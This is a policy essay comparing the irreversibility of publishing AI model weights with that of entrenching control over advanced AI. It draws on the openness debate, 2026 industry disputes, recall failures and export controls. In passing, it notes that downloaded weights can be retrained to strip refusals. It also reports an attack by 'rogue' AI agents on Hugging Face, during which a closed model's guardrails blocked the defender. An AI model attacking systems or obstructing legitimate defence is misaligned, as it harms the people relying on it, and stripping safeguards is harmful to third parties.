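# Releasing AI models and concentrating control over them: which mistake is harder to undo

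## The two mistakes and the argument between them

An AI model of the kind that runs a chatbot is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. After that, anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and modify it. So a company that has trained a model has to decide who gets the weights. It can publish them for anyone to download, or keep them on its own machines and sell access to the model. Governments can influence the decision, for instance by requiring tests before publication or by forbidding publication.

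Both courses risk a serious and lasting mistake. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that is highly capable in biology. Half a year later, researchers discover that a little extra training enables it to give competent guidance on making a pandemic virus. The company takes down the download page, but thousands of people already have the file, and the company can't identify most of them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described this worry in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026. He said a sufficiently capable model might make it quick to weaponise such viruses from widely available materials, while building a defence takes years even when it goes well.

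Suppose a government responds to this danger by confining the most capable models to its own agencies and a few licensed firms. It intends the rule to last until better safeguards exist. In the meantime, the governing party comes to rely on those models for surveillance and policing, while the courts, newspapers and opposition parties that might have checked it have no comparable models. By the time most people want the rule gone, they can no longer remove those who benefit from it. Control is entrenched when the people subject to it can no longer remove it by any available means.

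Both cases are invented, but people who build and study AI have argued about cases like these since at least 2015. The argument has recently moved from blogs and academic papers into national policy.

### Why a downloaded copy escapes its developer

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. As Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) explains, the developer need not publish the training data, the complete code or the training procedure, so an open-weight model is not necessarily "open source" in the strict sense. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service.

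A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users send their questions there. The developer can record these exchanges, refuse to answer, suspend a customer, replace the model overnight or switch it off. A replacement or shutdown affects every user at once, because none of them has a copy. Access can also end abruptly for political reasons. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

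None of those measures works on a downloaded copy, which sits on the user's disk and runs without any connection to the developer. The user can copy it, share it, or train it further, including to remove the refusals the developer built in. If the developer later publishes a corrected version, the user can ignore it.

Everyone in the present dispute seems to agree that released weights cannot be recalled. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from companies that defend open weights, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Amodei writes that the weights "cannot be withdrawn". The two sides disagree about how much follows from this. Closed models are not perfectly secure either, since thieves can steal their weights and competitors can train their own models on a closed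 model's answers, a technique called distillation.

### The argument from 2015 to 2017

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges, and its founders made wide distribution of AI part of its purpose. Their announcement of 11 December 2015, as OpenAI (2015) now displays it, calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original wording was the more guarded "as is possible safely". Conn (2015) reproduced the press release with that phrase the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) included it the next day.

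In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained how distribution would protect people, which the announcement does not do. Levy asked whether OpenAI would be handing its work to a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that society already restrains bad people because most people are good and act together, and that many AIs would likewise restrain the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI far more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it failed or fell into the wrong hands.

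The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied within a week on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined idealists in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T engine parts, but that destroys a hemisphere if built slightly wrong, and they send the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but within a week bombs have destroyed both hemispheres.

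The parable illustrated an argument about incentives. Alexander compared a careful developer, Dr. Good, who tests a system for as long as necessary, with Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any even race because skipping the tests is faster. The hope is that Dr. Good will have a lead because the best researchers work for him. But if he publishes his results, Dr. Amoral can download them and start the machine while the tests are still running, so the least careful person in the world decides when it starts.

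Alexander did see a benefit in openness. If AI improves slowly and people can control it easily, sharing it prevents a sole owner from gaining too much power. He thought this benefit too small to justify the risk if progress were sudden and control hard, partly because concentrated power had been corrected before. Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft, governments break up or regulate companies that grow too strong, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons had lasted only a few years. These examples of recovery vary in strength. The first two assume a government that is separate from the AI's holder and stronger than it, so they are little reassurance where the government is the holder. The nuclear monopoly ended, by Alexander's own account, because the Russians stole the designs, which means that proliferation, the spread of a capability to many actors, undid the concentration.

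OpenAI's leaders intended to limit their openness eventually. Willison (2024) quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever, the laboratory's research director, accepted that publishing everything helps unscrupulous people if progress is abrupt and an unsafe AI is easier to build than a safe one. As the technology came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open." Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that safety researchers were divided as well, and thought the fear of a few people determining an advanced AI's values was justified.

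When the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the question, he knew of no academic work on it. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) separates two problems. The control problem is how to build an advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions it empowers to use it for the common good. Openness affects both, mainly by making the race between developers closer, since they all start from the same methods.

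Bostrom thought a close race was bad for the control problem. Suppose the safety work on a finished system takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can stop to do it and stay ahead, while one with a month's lead would be overtaken. Similarly, a developer needs a large lead to stay ahead while using a safety measure that makes its system run a hundred times slower. He thought the effects on the political problem were mixed. A close race makes it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits, but it also makes worldwide coordination harder, which matters if some technology favours attack over defence. His example was an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and prohibitively expensive to guard against. If many independent groups can make it, one of them will eventually release it, by accident or on purpose.

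Bostrom also did not think that openness always disperses power. If computing power is the bottleneck, sharing the methods shifts influence towards those who own the most computers, roughly those who were already rich and powerful. If ideas are the bottleneck, openness helps small groups, and he gave a simple model of why. Suppose that building an AI takes *k* key ideas and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. After *y* years a lone researcher has a particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a team of *n* has it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). The team's chance of holding all *k* ideas is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times the individual's. With *ry* at 0.1 and a team of ten, that ratio is about 6.6 when one idea is missing and about 290 when three are. Secrecy therefore favours large organisations, because it forces each group to find every idea alone.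 Under openness, almost anyone may find the last missing idea, and if powerful hardware is already available, a very small group could end up in charge.

Bostrom tentatively concluded that openness is probably good in the near term, but that its effect on the race seems to worsen both existential-risk problems. He allowed that a laboratory might start open and close later, but noted that closing may be harder than opening and that openness that a laboratory can revoke is not a credible promise to share. The peer-reviewed version, Bostrom (2017), appeared in *Global Policy*.

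Bostrom was writing mostly about source code and scientific ideas. With published weights, people can use and adapt a finished model, but they can't learn from the weights alone how to train its successor. His argument about races therefore applies only partly to open-weight models, though the argument about the microorganism still holds almost unchanged.

### The dispute in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed almost as well as the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the industry letter to that release and to talk in the Trump administration of acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories accused of illicit distillation.

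The letter was dated 24 July, and its most prominent champion was Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories at launch, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A day later, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32, including OpenAI. Google signed later. By 3 August, Microsoft listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

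The signatories argue that open weights create competition among developers and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They say that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models produces "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers. On misuse, they argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models, and that outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in a model they can inspect. They cite open-source software as precedent.

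The precedent fits less well when a model's capability harms third parties. People have good reason to install a repair when a flaw in a program harms them, but a user who wants the harmful capability will keep the old model file.

There is at least one real case of a defender needing an open-weight model. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a repost of a CNBC report, describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tried to analyse an attack on its systems by rogue OpenAI agents. It first used Anthropic's closed model Fable 5, but the model's guardrails could not identify Hugging Face as the defender. It then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack quickly. The incident supports the claim that a defender can need a model that no outside supplier can restrict. It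 is much weaker evidence that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

Amodei's statement for Anthropic is less hostile to open models than some commentary suggested. He says Anthropic has never advocated a ban, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agrees with the signatories about access and customer control, and partly about competition. He rejects their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defence. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants testing to settle the question. He proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

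Amodei also worries about concentration. The signatories write mainly about markets and suppliers, whereas his first concern is an authoritarian government that uses superior AI to gain "permanent military superiority" or to repress its own people, perhaps with a model trained in secret and never released. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) summarises a later post in which he accepted that AI tends to concentrate power, because performance improves with the resources spent on it. He argued that open weights mostly shift that power to whoever has the most computing capacity, which is close to Bostrom's point about hardware. Amodei's remedy is rules that constrain the leading companies while leaving room for open models.

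The practical disagreement is about timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants the evidence before release. If an open-weight model's harms are demonstrated only after release, it is too late to recall that model, though the evidence can still inform decisions about the next one. Testing before release prevents harm only if somebody has the authority to act on the results, and that authority is itself a power over who may have advanced AI. Amodei also admits that effective testing would have to be global and include China.

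The companies in this argument have commercial interests, but those interests don't settle it. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models, but so does OpenAI, which signed.

The American government has so far leaned towards the signatories. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models would leave out open ones. Xinhua added that the exemption covers American open-weight models and might lapse for one that made a leap in capability. In late November a White House official again declared "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Chinese models are a partial exception. The Straits Times' *Trump administration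 weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan to make American companies disclose their use of these models, although officials had stopped short of restrictions.

Each camp has said more about how bad the outcome it fears would be than about how long that outcome would last or what might end it. Which mistake is harder to undo? If both may be permanent, how should a developer or a government choose between them?

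## How to measure whether a mistake can be undone

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every action is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. A person who plays tennis instead of working this afternoon can't get the afternoon back. This sense is too broad to help anyone choose, since it covers both a game of tennis and the extinction of a species. People who call a mistake irreversible usually mean something narrower, and they could mean at least three things.

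### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People who call a mistake irreversible may mean that nobody can undo the act itself, as with publishing a model's weights. By this test, release looks like a much worse mistake than passing a law that limits advanced AI to a few licensed firms, since the legislature can quickly repeal the law.

They may instead mean that the effects persist, whether or not the act is reversed. An act's effective irreversibility is the degree to which its effects persist. This can be low even for an act that nobody can take back. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but calls for no special precautions. Effective irreversibility can also be high when the act itself is easy to reverse. Repealing the licensing law would not give the opposition back the years in which the governing party had better surveillance than anyone else, and after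 those years the party may be able to prevent the repeal.

Or they may mean that undoing the mistake would cost more than anyone will pay. Sunstein thinks the line between reversible and irreversible harm may be a continuum of cost. People can restore many developed areas, and even lost forests, but sometimes at a prohibitive price. Karl-Göran Mäler's *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (2002) models this. A planner develops some land in one period. In the next, knowing more about what the land was worth in its natural state, she can restore some of it at a fixed cost per unit. If that cost is infinite, the development is fully irreversible. If it is finite, in a range of cases she still wishes she had developed less but restores nothing, because restoring even one unit would cost more than it is worth.

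A mistake can also become harder to undo while people are deciding whether to undo it. Sunstein describes a ruling by Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, on officials who approve a project before studying its environmental effects. Breyer thought they would be less willing to abandon a nearly finished project than one that had just started, partly because people dislike tearing down what they have built. Similarly, if a country's hospitals and tax offices depended on one company's AI, the country could replace the company, but each year of dependence would make that more expensive.

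### Why a precautionary rule is not enough

Sunstein also gives two reasons why permanence should matter beyond the size of the harm. The first, from environmental economics, is that an irreversible step gives up the chance to act on better information later, and that chance has a value (option value). The second, from environmental ethics, is that when a species dies out, the world loses something unique that people don't value in the way they value money. Sunstein adds that such things are not infinitely valuable, since people trade them against other goods all the time.

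His earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), turned these concerns into two rules for regulators. When a harm is irreversible and its size and likelihood are unknown, regulators should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. When the worst case is a catastrophe, they should take extra precautions against it.

Sunstein acknowledges that there are often irreversible losses whichever option is chosen. Burning less coal may mean building more nuclear plants, which carry lasting risks, and money spent on new equipment can't be recovered. American courts faced the same problem. Some appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable and that they should therefore halt projects that threatened it. But they made an exception where halting a project would also do irreparable damage, for instance where blocking a logging road would stop foresters from removing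 diseased trees, letting the infection spread. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides.

Releasing model weights and restricting them can both be irreversible, so a rule against irreversible options would exclude both. The comparison therefore has to be about how much harm each mistake would do and how long that harm would last.

### Permanent loss of potential

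Writers on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's whole future, have thought hardest about mistakes that allow no recovery. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes three ways to lose that potential: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation that cannot be reversed, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that it cannot leave.

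A mistake in releasing a model could conceivably lead to extinction or collapse, for example through an engineered pandemic. Entrenched control would be a kind of dystopia. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that one form of dystopia would be "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has gained global power. He added that humanity can't learn from such mistakes by trial and error, because it wouldn't get a second trial. He also warned that institutions that believe they must never fail even once might overreach in trying to protect humanity and diminish its potential in a different way.

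The word "permanent" is the weak point in these definitions. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out, but that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. If "potential" means the best future still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed hardly any, since the good future remains possible. Greaves finds that unacceptable, and it's hard to disagree. She concludes that the relevant measure is the loss of expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. This makes permanence a matter of degree, which also suits less extreme cases, such as a firm that dominates for ten years or a regime that lasts for sixty, where the harm is real but not permanent.

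### A common measure

A simple formula can put such cases on one scale. Suppose a mistake does harm K immediately and further harm L in every year that the bad situation lasts. K is a one-off loss, such as deaths, that remains even if people later correct the situation. Each year, the situation has a chance h of ending, called the recovery rate. People usually give later harm less weight than present harm, so a harm one year away counts as 1/(1 + r) of the same harm today, where r is the discount rate.

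Call V the expected cost of the yearly harm, seen from the start. By the end of the first year people have suffered L. With probability h the situation is then over and costs nothing more. With probability 1 − h it continues, and everyone is exactly where they were a year earlier, with V still ahead of them. All of this lies a year away, so

V = [L + (1 − h)V] / (1 + r).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + r gives V + rV = L + V − hV. The single V on each side cancels, which leaves (r + h)V = L, or V = L/(r + h). With the immediate harm added, the expected cost of the mistake is

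**K + L/(r + h).**

L can be an expected value. If a published model creates a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm, L is 10, even though most years would pass without a disaster.

Take L = 10 and r = 0.02. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real model or government.

| Recovery rate h | Average duration | Chance it still continues after 10 years | Cost of the yearly part |
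|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.1% | about 19 |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 82% | 250 |
| 0 | no end | 100% | 500 |

At this discount rate, a situation that lasts fifty years on average does half as much harm as one that never ends. Someone who fears an entrenched government therefore needs to show only that the recovery rate would be as low as a few per cent a year, not that the government would last for ever.

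A mistake that is corrected quickly can still cause a large loss. The yearly harm adds up to about 231 units less when h is 0.5 than when it is 0.02, so a quickly corrected mistake is as bad as the slow one if its one-off loss is about 231 units greater, or roughly 23 years' worth of the yearly harm, all at the start. In an extreme and deliberately unrealistic example from Greaves, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment, then dies, and by 2200 the world is back to normal. With enough victims, this is as bad as extinction, even though it ends. In the formula, this mistake has a high h and an enormous K.

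A yearly chance of recovery differs from the chance that recovery ever comes, though the two are easy to confuse. The 1% in Greaves's dictatorship is the chance that anyone ever overthrows it. If h were 1% a year, the regime would more likely than not fall within a century, and the yearly part of the loss would be about 333. With a 1% chance in total, the loss is at least 495, almost the same as with no chance of recovery.

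### What the measure leaves out

The formula assumes a constant recovery rate, but a ruler may become harder to remove the longer he stays. If a situation has an even chance of ending in its first year and no chance afterwards, the yearly part of the loss is about 255. Assuming that the first year's odds continue would give an estimate of 19.

The people affected may also not know the rate. In another of Greaves's examples, an AI-backed dictatorship can never fall, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still reasonably hopes it will be overthrown. Suppose they think the recovery rate h is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0. The right method is to work out the cost in each case and average the two, which gives about 260. Using the average rate, 0.25, would wrongly give about 37. A serious possibility of permanence accounts for most of the expected cost, even when the average recovery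 rate looks comfortable.

Recovery may also be partial. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if something can be done about it but not enough, and notes that outsiders may never know whether it was enough. The formula can account for partial recovery if we split the harm into parts, each with its own recovery rate. For example, a country might hold free elections again within a few years of a regime's fall but take decades to rebuild independent courts.

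Putting K and L in a common unit is harder, because there is no agreed way to express deaths and lost political freedom in one. The formula makes this somewhat easier because it needs only a ratio, which means judging how many years of this kind of rule would be as bad as a given number of deaths. Reasonable people will give very different answers, so an analyst should show the result under several of them. Whoever decides on a release or a restriction makes this trade-off even if they refuse to answer.

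The discount rate matters a lot for permanent harms and hardly at all for short ones. If r falls from 0.02 to 0.001, the discounted total of the yearly part rises from about 19 to about 20 when h is 0.5, from 250 to 476 when h is 0.02, and from 500 to 10,000 when h is zero. With no discounting, a harm that never ends has no finite total. This explains much of the disagreement about how much worse a permanent harm is than a long one. Ord thinks that people in the distant future count as much as people now, so for him a permanent dystopia is vastly worse than a very long one. An official who discounts at 2% would count the permanent one as only twice as bad as a long one with h of 0.02.

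One argument for discounting, which Sunstein takes from the economist Thomas Schelling and others, is that later generations will be richer and know more, so they will handle their problems better than we could. This is plausible for many kinds of pollution, but much less so for a mistake that destroys the wealth or freedom they would need, and Sunstein grants that waiting can reduce later generations' flexibility. Mäler adds a technical reason for caution, which is that interest rates tend to be lower in futures where resources are scarcer and investment less productive. If the damage is also greatest in those futures, applying the average rate to the average damage understates the expected cost.

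Finally, h describes what will happen, which may be far from what people could achieve if they all acted well. Greaves considers measuring humanity's potential on the assumption that humanity follows the best possible course, an idea Ord had also discussed, but rejects it. Locked-in dictatorships are catastrophes largely because nobody expects humanity to follow the best course under them. For a mistake to be undone, then, somebody must have both the means and a reason to undo it. It is not enough that a population could in principle remove its rulers, or that governments could in principle agree to build defences against a released model.

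Ord's division of dystopias by who wants them helps answer that question. According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a dystopia is undesired if none of the actors living under it want it, enforced if some do, and desired if most or all do. People may remain in an undesired dystopia because they can't coordinate their escape. An enforced dystopia has defenders, so escape depends on whether its opponents can overcome them. Hardly anyone will try to end a desired dystopia, so h may be close to zero even though no force holds people there.

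### Questions for any case

The immediate loss from releasing a model might be the deaths in an attack that occurs before anyone can respond, while the immediate loss from concentrating control might be the people killed or imprisoned during a seizure of power. A restriction introduced through ordinary legislation may cause almost no immediate loss, which makes it easy to overlook how much the harm depends on how long the restriction lasts.

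One measure is the harm or risk that continues after the mistake. A published model may carry a risk of misuse every year it remains dangerous, and that risk can be large before anything has gone wrong. If control over AI becomes entrenched, people may lose political rights, income or safety year after year.

Whether a mistake can be undone depends partly on who could undo it and whether they would want to. After a model's release, recovery depends less on the developer than on governments, security companies and vaccine makers, who usually want to succeed. Recovery from concentrated control may depend on voters, courts, rival firms or foreign states, but those with the most power over the outcome may benefit from the status quo.

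How fast people could undo the mistake has to be compared with how fast it does harm. If Amodei is right that a capable model could make a virus quick to weaponise while a defence takes years, most of the loss could come before the defence is ready, and a high recovery rate afterwards would save little.

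## After a release: what can still be recalled or restricted

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still delete the official copy or change the licence. A government can order websites to remove their copies, put conditions on the cloud companies that run the model, limit the supply of chips and prosecute people who misuse it. Some of these measures are meant to recall the model, leaving nobody with a usable copy, which is nearly impossible once it has spread. Others are meant to reduce use, so that fewer people run the model or do harm with it even though copies survive. In the formula K + L/(r + h), a recall would raise the recovery rate h, while reducing use mostly lowers the yearly harm L.

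### Attempts to withdraw a model

Meta announced the language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered its weights only to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a torrent on the forum 4chan, which let people download the weights from one another's computers. Meta sent takedown notices to hosting sites, but these could not stop the torrent because it had no central host. Within another week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. In July, Meta released the next version for almost anyone to download.

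Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and took it down within about a day, explaining that they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Users had already downloaded it, and they uploaded it again from their own accounts.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, stayed on its official page for much longer, about 22 months. The start-up Runway put it on Hugging Face in October 2022 and removed it in August 2024. In between, the Stanford Internet Observatory found suspected child abuse images in the model's training data and urged hosts to stop distributing versions without safety measures. The removal broke programs that downloaded the model automatically from Runway's page, but their owners only had to switch to a copy that another user had uploaded.

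Hosts have had similar trouble with small add-ons that make an image generator depict a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake variants, with almost 15 million downloads in total. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular host for such files, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face.

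These cases don't prove that recall always fails, because people notice when a popular model survives its withdrawal, while an obscure one could vanish without anyone reporting it. But people would probably want to keep a model with a valuable dangerous skill. The length of exposure also mattered little, since copies survived after one day as well as after 22 months. The cases are weaker evidence about use. Civitai's ban may have put off many casual users, but a count of surviving files can't show how many.

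### Deletion, takedown orders and licences

Deleting the official copy stops only people who have not yet downloaded the model and won't search for it elsewhere. Ordering the large hosts to remove their copies goes further, because it makes the model harder to find. A host can find exact copies by comparing a digital fingerprint of each file, but compressing the model or training it slightly changes the fingerprint. The order also does not reach copies on private disks, in torrents or on uncooperative foreign hosts. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can get round the safeguards built into open weights, and that later fixes do not reach existing copies.

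Revoking a licence can make it unlawful to use a model, but it doesn't delete the file. Often the developer can't revoke the licence either. Microsoft's researchers released WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is expressly irrevocable for users who keep to its terms. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developers had no connection to users' machines that would let them do so.

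A licence works better against companies that have something to lose. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it asked only that very large commercial products display the model's name, as Willison (2026) recounts. For K3, it requires a separate agreement with large businesses that sell access to the model. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, puts the threshold at $20 million in yearly revenue, which almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds. Moonshot can therefore bargain with the big hosts and perhaps refuse them, but it has no such leverage over a criminal group running the model on its own machines.

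### Kimi K3 and the hardware barrier

A user also needs a computer that can run the model. Moonshot offered K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, which are specialised AI chips. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, concludes that for people without such equipment, being able to download a model is still far from being able to use it.

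K3 can run on less hardware than the recommendation suggests. The cloud company Northflank points out that Moonshot published no minimum, and Lambda, another cloud company, ran the full model on 16 chips. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?*, estimated that running K3 at a practical speed would take 12 to 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, in a system costing 100 to 200 million yen. He thought this was unrealistic for individuals but feasible for companies and research institutes.

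Compression further reduces the hardware needed to run the model. The published file takes up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter less precisely makes the file smaller but the model somewhat less accurate. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* describes a 594-gigabyte version, or about 1.7 bits per parameter. Unsloth reports running its most compressed version on four Nvidia B200 chips at 36 tokens, or word fragments, per second. According to Qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, other compressed copies run on a single machine with eight older H100 chips and two terabytes of ordinary memory.

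Memory is a bigger obstacle than calculation because K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, but may need different ones for the next. One contributor to the Unsloth discussion page kept the original files on the disk of a second-hand server with no accelerator, and loaded only the parts he needed into its 128 gigabytes of memory. He informally reported a speed of just over one token per second, at which a 1,000-token answer takes about a quarter of an hour. That is too slow for most work, but perhaps not for someone who needs only a few answers and can wait.

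All this happened quickly. On the day K3 was released, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced software for running it and training it further. Two days later, the Hugging Face user hudabey converted a copy to a common format for local use (*Kimi K3 GGUF*, 2026), although the standard program for that format could not yet run it.

Even the compressed copies of K3 take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a version for an ordinary home computer would have to be a much smaller model trained on K3's answers. Developers sometimes publish such models themselves. Commey notes that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released six alongside its R1 model in January 2025. A smaller model may lose some of the original's skills, including dangerous ones, so people who can run it do not necessarily gain all of the original's dangerous skills.

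The hardware requirements prevent most individuals from running K3 at useful speeds, but do little to stop a state or a well-funded company or criminal group. They also exclude defenders such as small hospitals, one of Commey's examples, which may lack the memory, chips and staff to run a large model even when the weights are free.

### Cloud companies and chips

Since few people can run K3 themselves, most will use it through a company that hosts it, and a host has many of the same powers as the developer of a closed model. Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models, can under its terms suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which favours abandoning ineffective export controls, argues that firms providing access are often best placed to deal with misuse. A government could require such firms to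 check their customers' identities and watch for dangerous requests. That would cover much of the use of a model as large as K3, but not of a model that runs on a laptop. It would also miss customers who rent bare machines and install the model themselves, unless the rules covered those rentals too.

The American government has also restricted access to advanced chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it has reason to know that the centre will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of computing power, measured as "total processing performance". An H100 chip scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 95 machines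 like the one on which Qtum ran its compressed K3.

A rule on that scale can hinder the training of a successor to K3, or a Chinese company that wants to serve millions of customers from abroad. It won't stop a small group from running a few copies, and it doesn't cover misuse by people with no link to the listed countries. Its legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had earlier advised that the export rules didn't cover supplying computing capacity, and had supported a bill to extend its powers.

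### Bans and export controls on the weights themselves

Export law can do much more before a model's weights are published than after. In June 2026, a Commerce Department letter imposed a licence requirement that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The department relied on existing law, chiefly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes treating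 access to a model as an export under that law as novel. The letter cut off the models' users for nearly three weeks, but no letter to Moonshot could cut off people who already have K3. Khawam thinks controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

An earlier American rule accepted this limit. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one, measured by the computing used in training. Publishing a very powerful model would therefore have lifted the controls on weaker closed ones too. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not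 enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

By mid-2026 some American officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press. A ban on using K3 would affect companies that obey American law, which might be most of its commercial users in the country, but people planning a serious crime with the model would have little reason to comply. A Just Security article found that controls on exporting open models would require developers to verify who was downloading them, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. A second Just Security article warned that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. These are good reasons not to expect much from a ban by one country, but they don't show that developers should be free to release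 anything. The Tech Policy Press article calls a ban a terrible idea but still supports requiring developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

The Chinese government could do more about Chinese models, because it can act before their developers publish. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) analyses a draft of 16 October 2026 that would add 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to China's export control list. Exporters had to begin registering immediately, although it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. If the final rules stop laboratories from publishing weights, they will affect K3's successors, but copies of K3 already abroad would remain there.

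### Prosecuting misuse

A state can also leave the model alone and punish what people do with it. The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The law applies whichever model produced the image, so it still works when copies of the model survive. It is much less useful against offenders who are anonymous or abroad, and prosecutors can act only after the first victims have been harmed.

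Reducing use of a released model helps more when the harm grows with the number of users. Harm from deepfakes largely does, so if hosting bans and prosecutions deter half of the offenders, they may prevent about half of the harm. But if a model could help make a pandemic virus, one competent group might be enough to cause the harm, and that group is more likely than most users to have money for hardware and to ignore a licence or a ban. Measures that stopped 99 of every 100 users could therefore leave most of the pandemic risk in place.

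## After a release: how obsolescence and new defences change its effects

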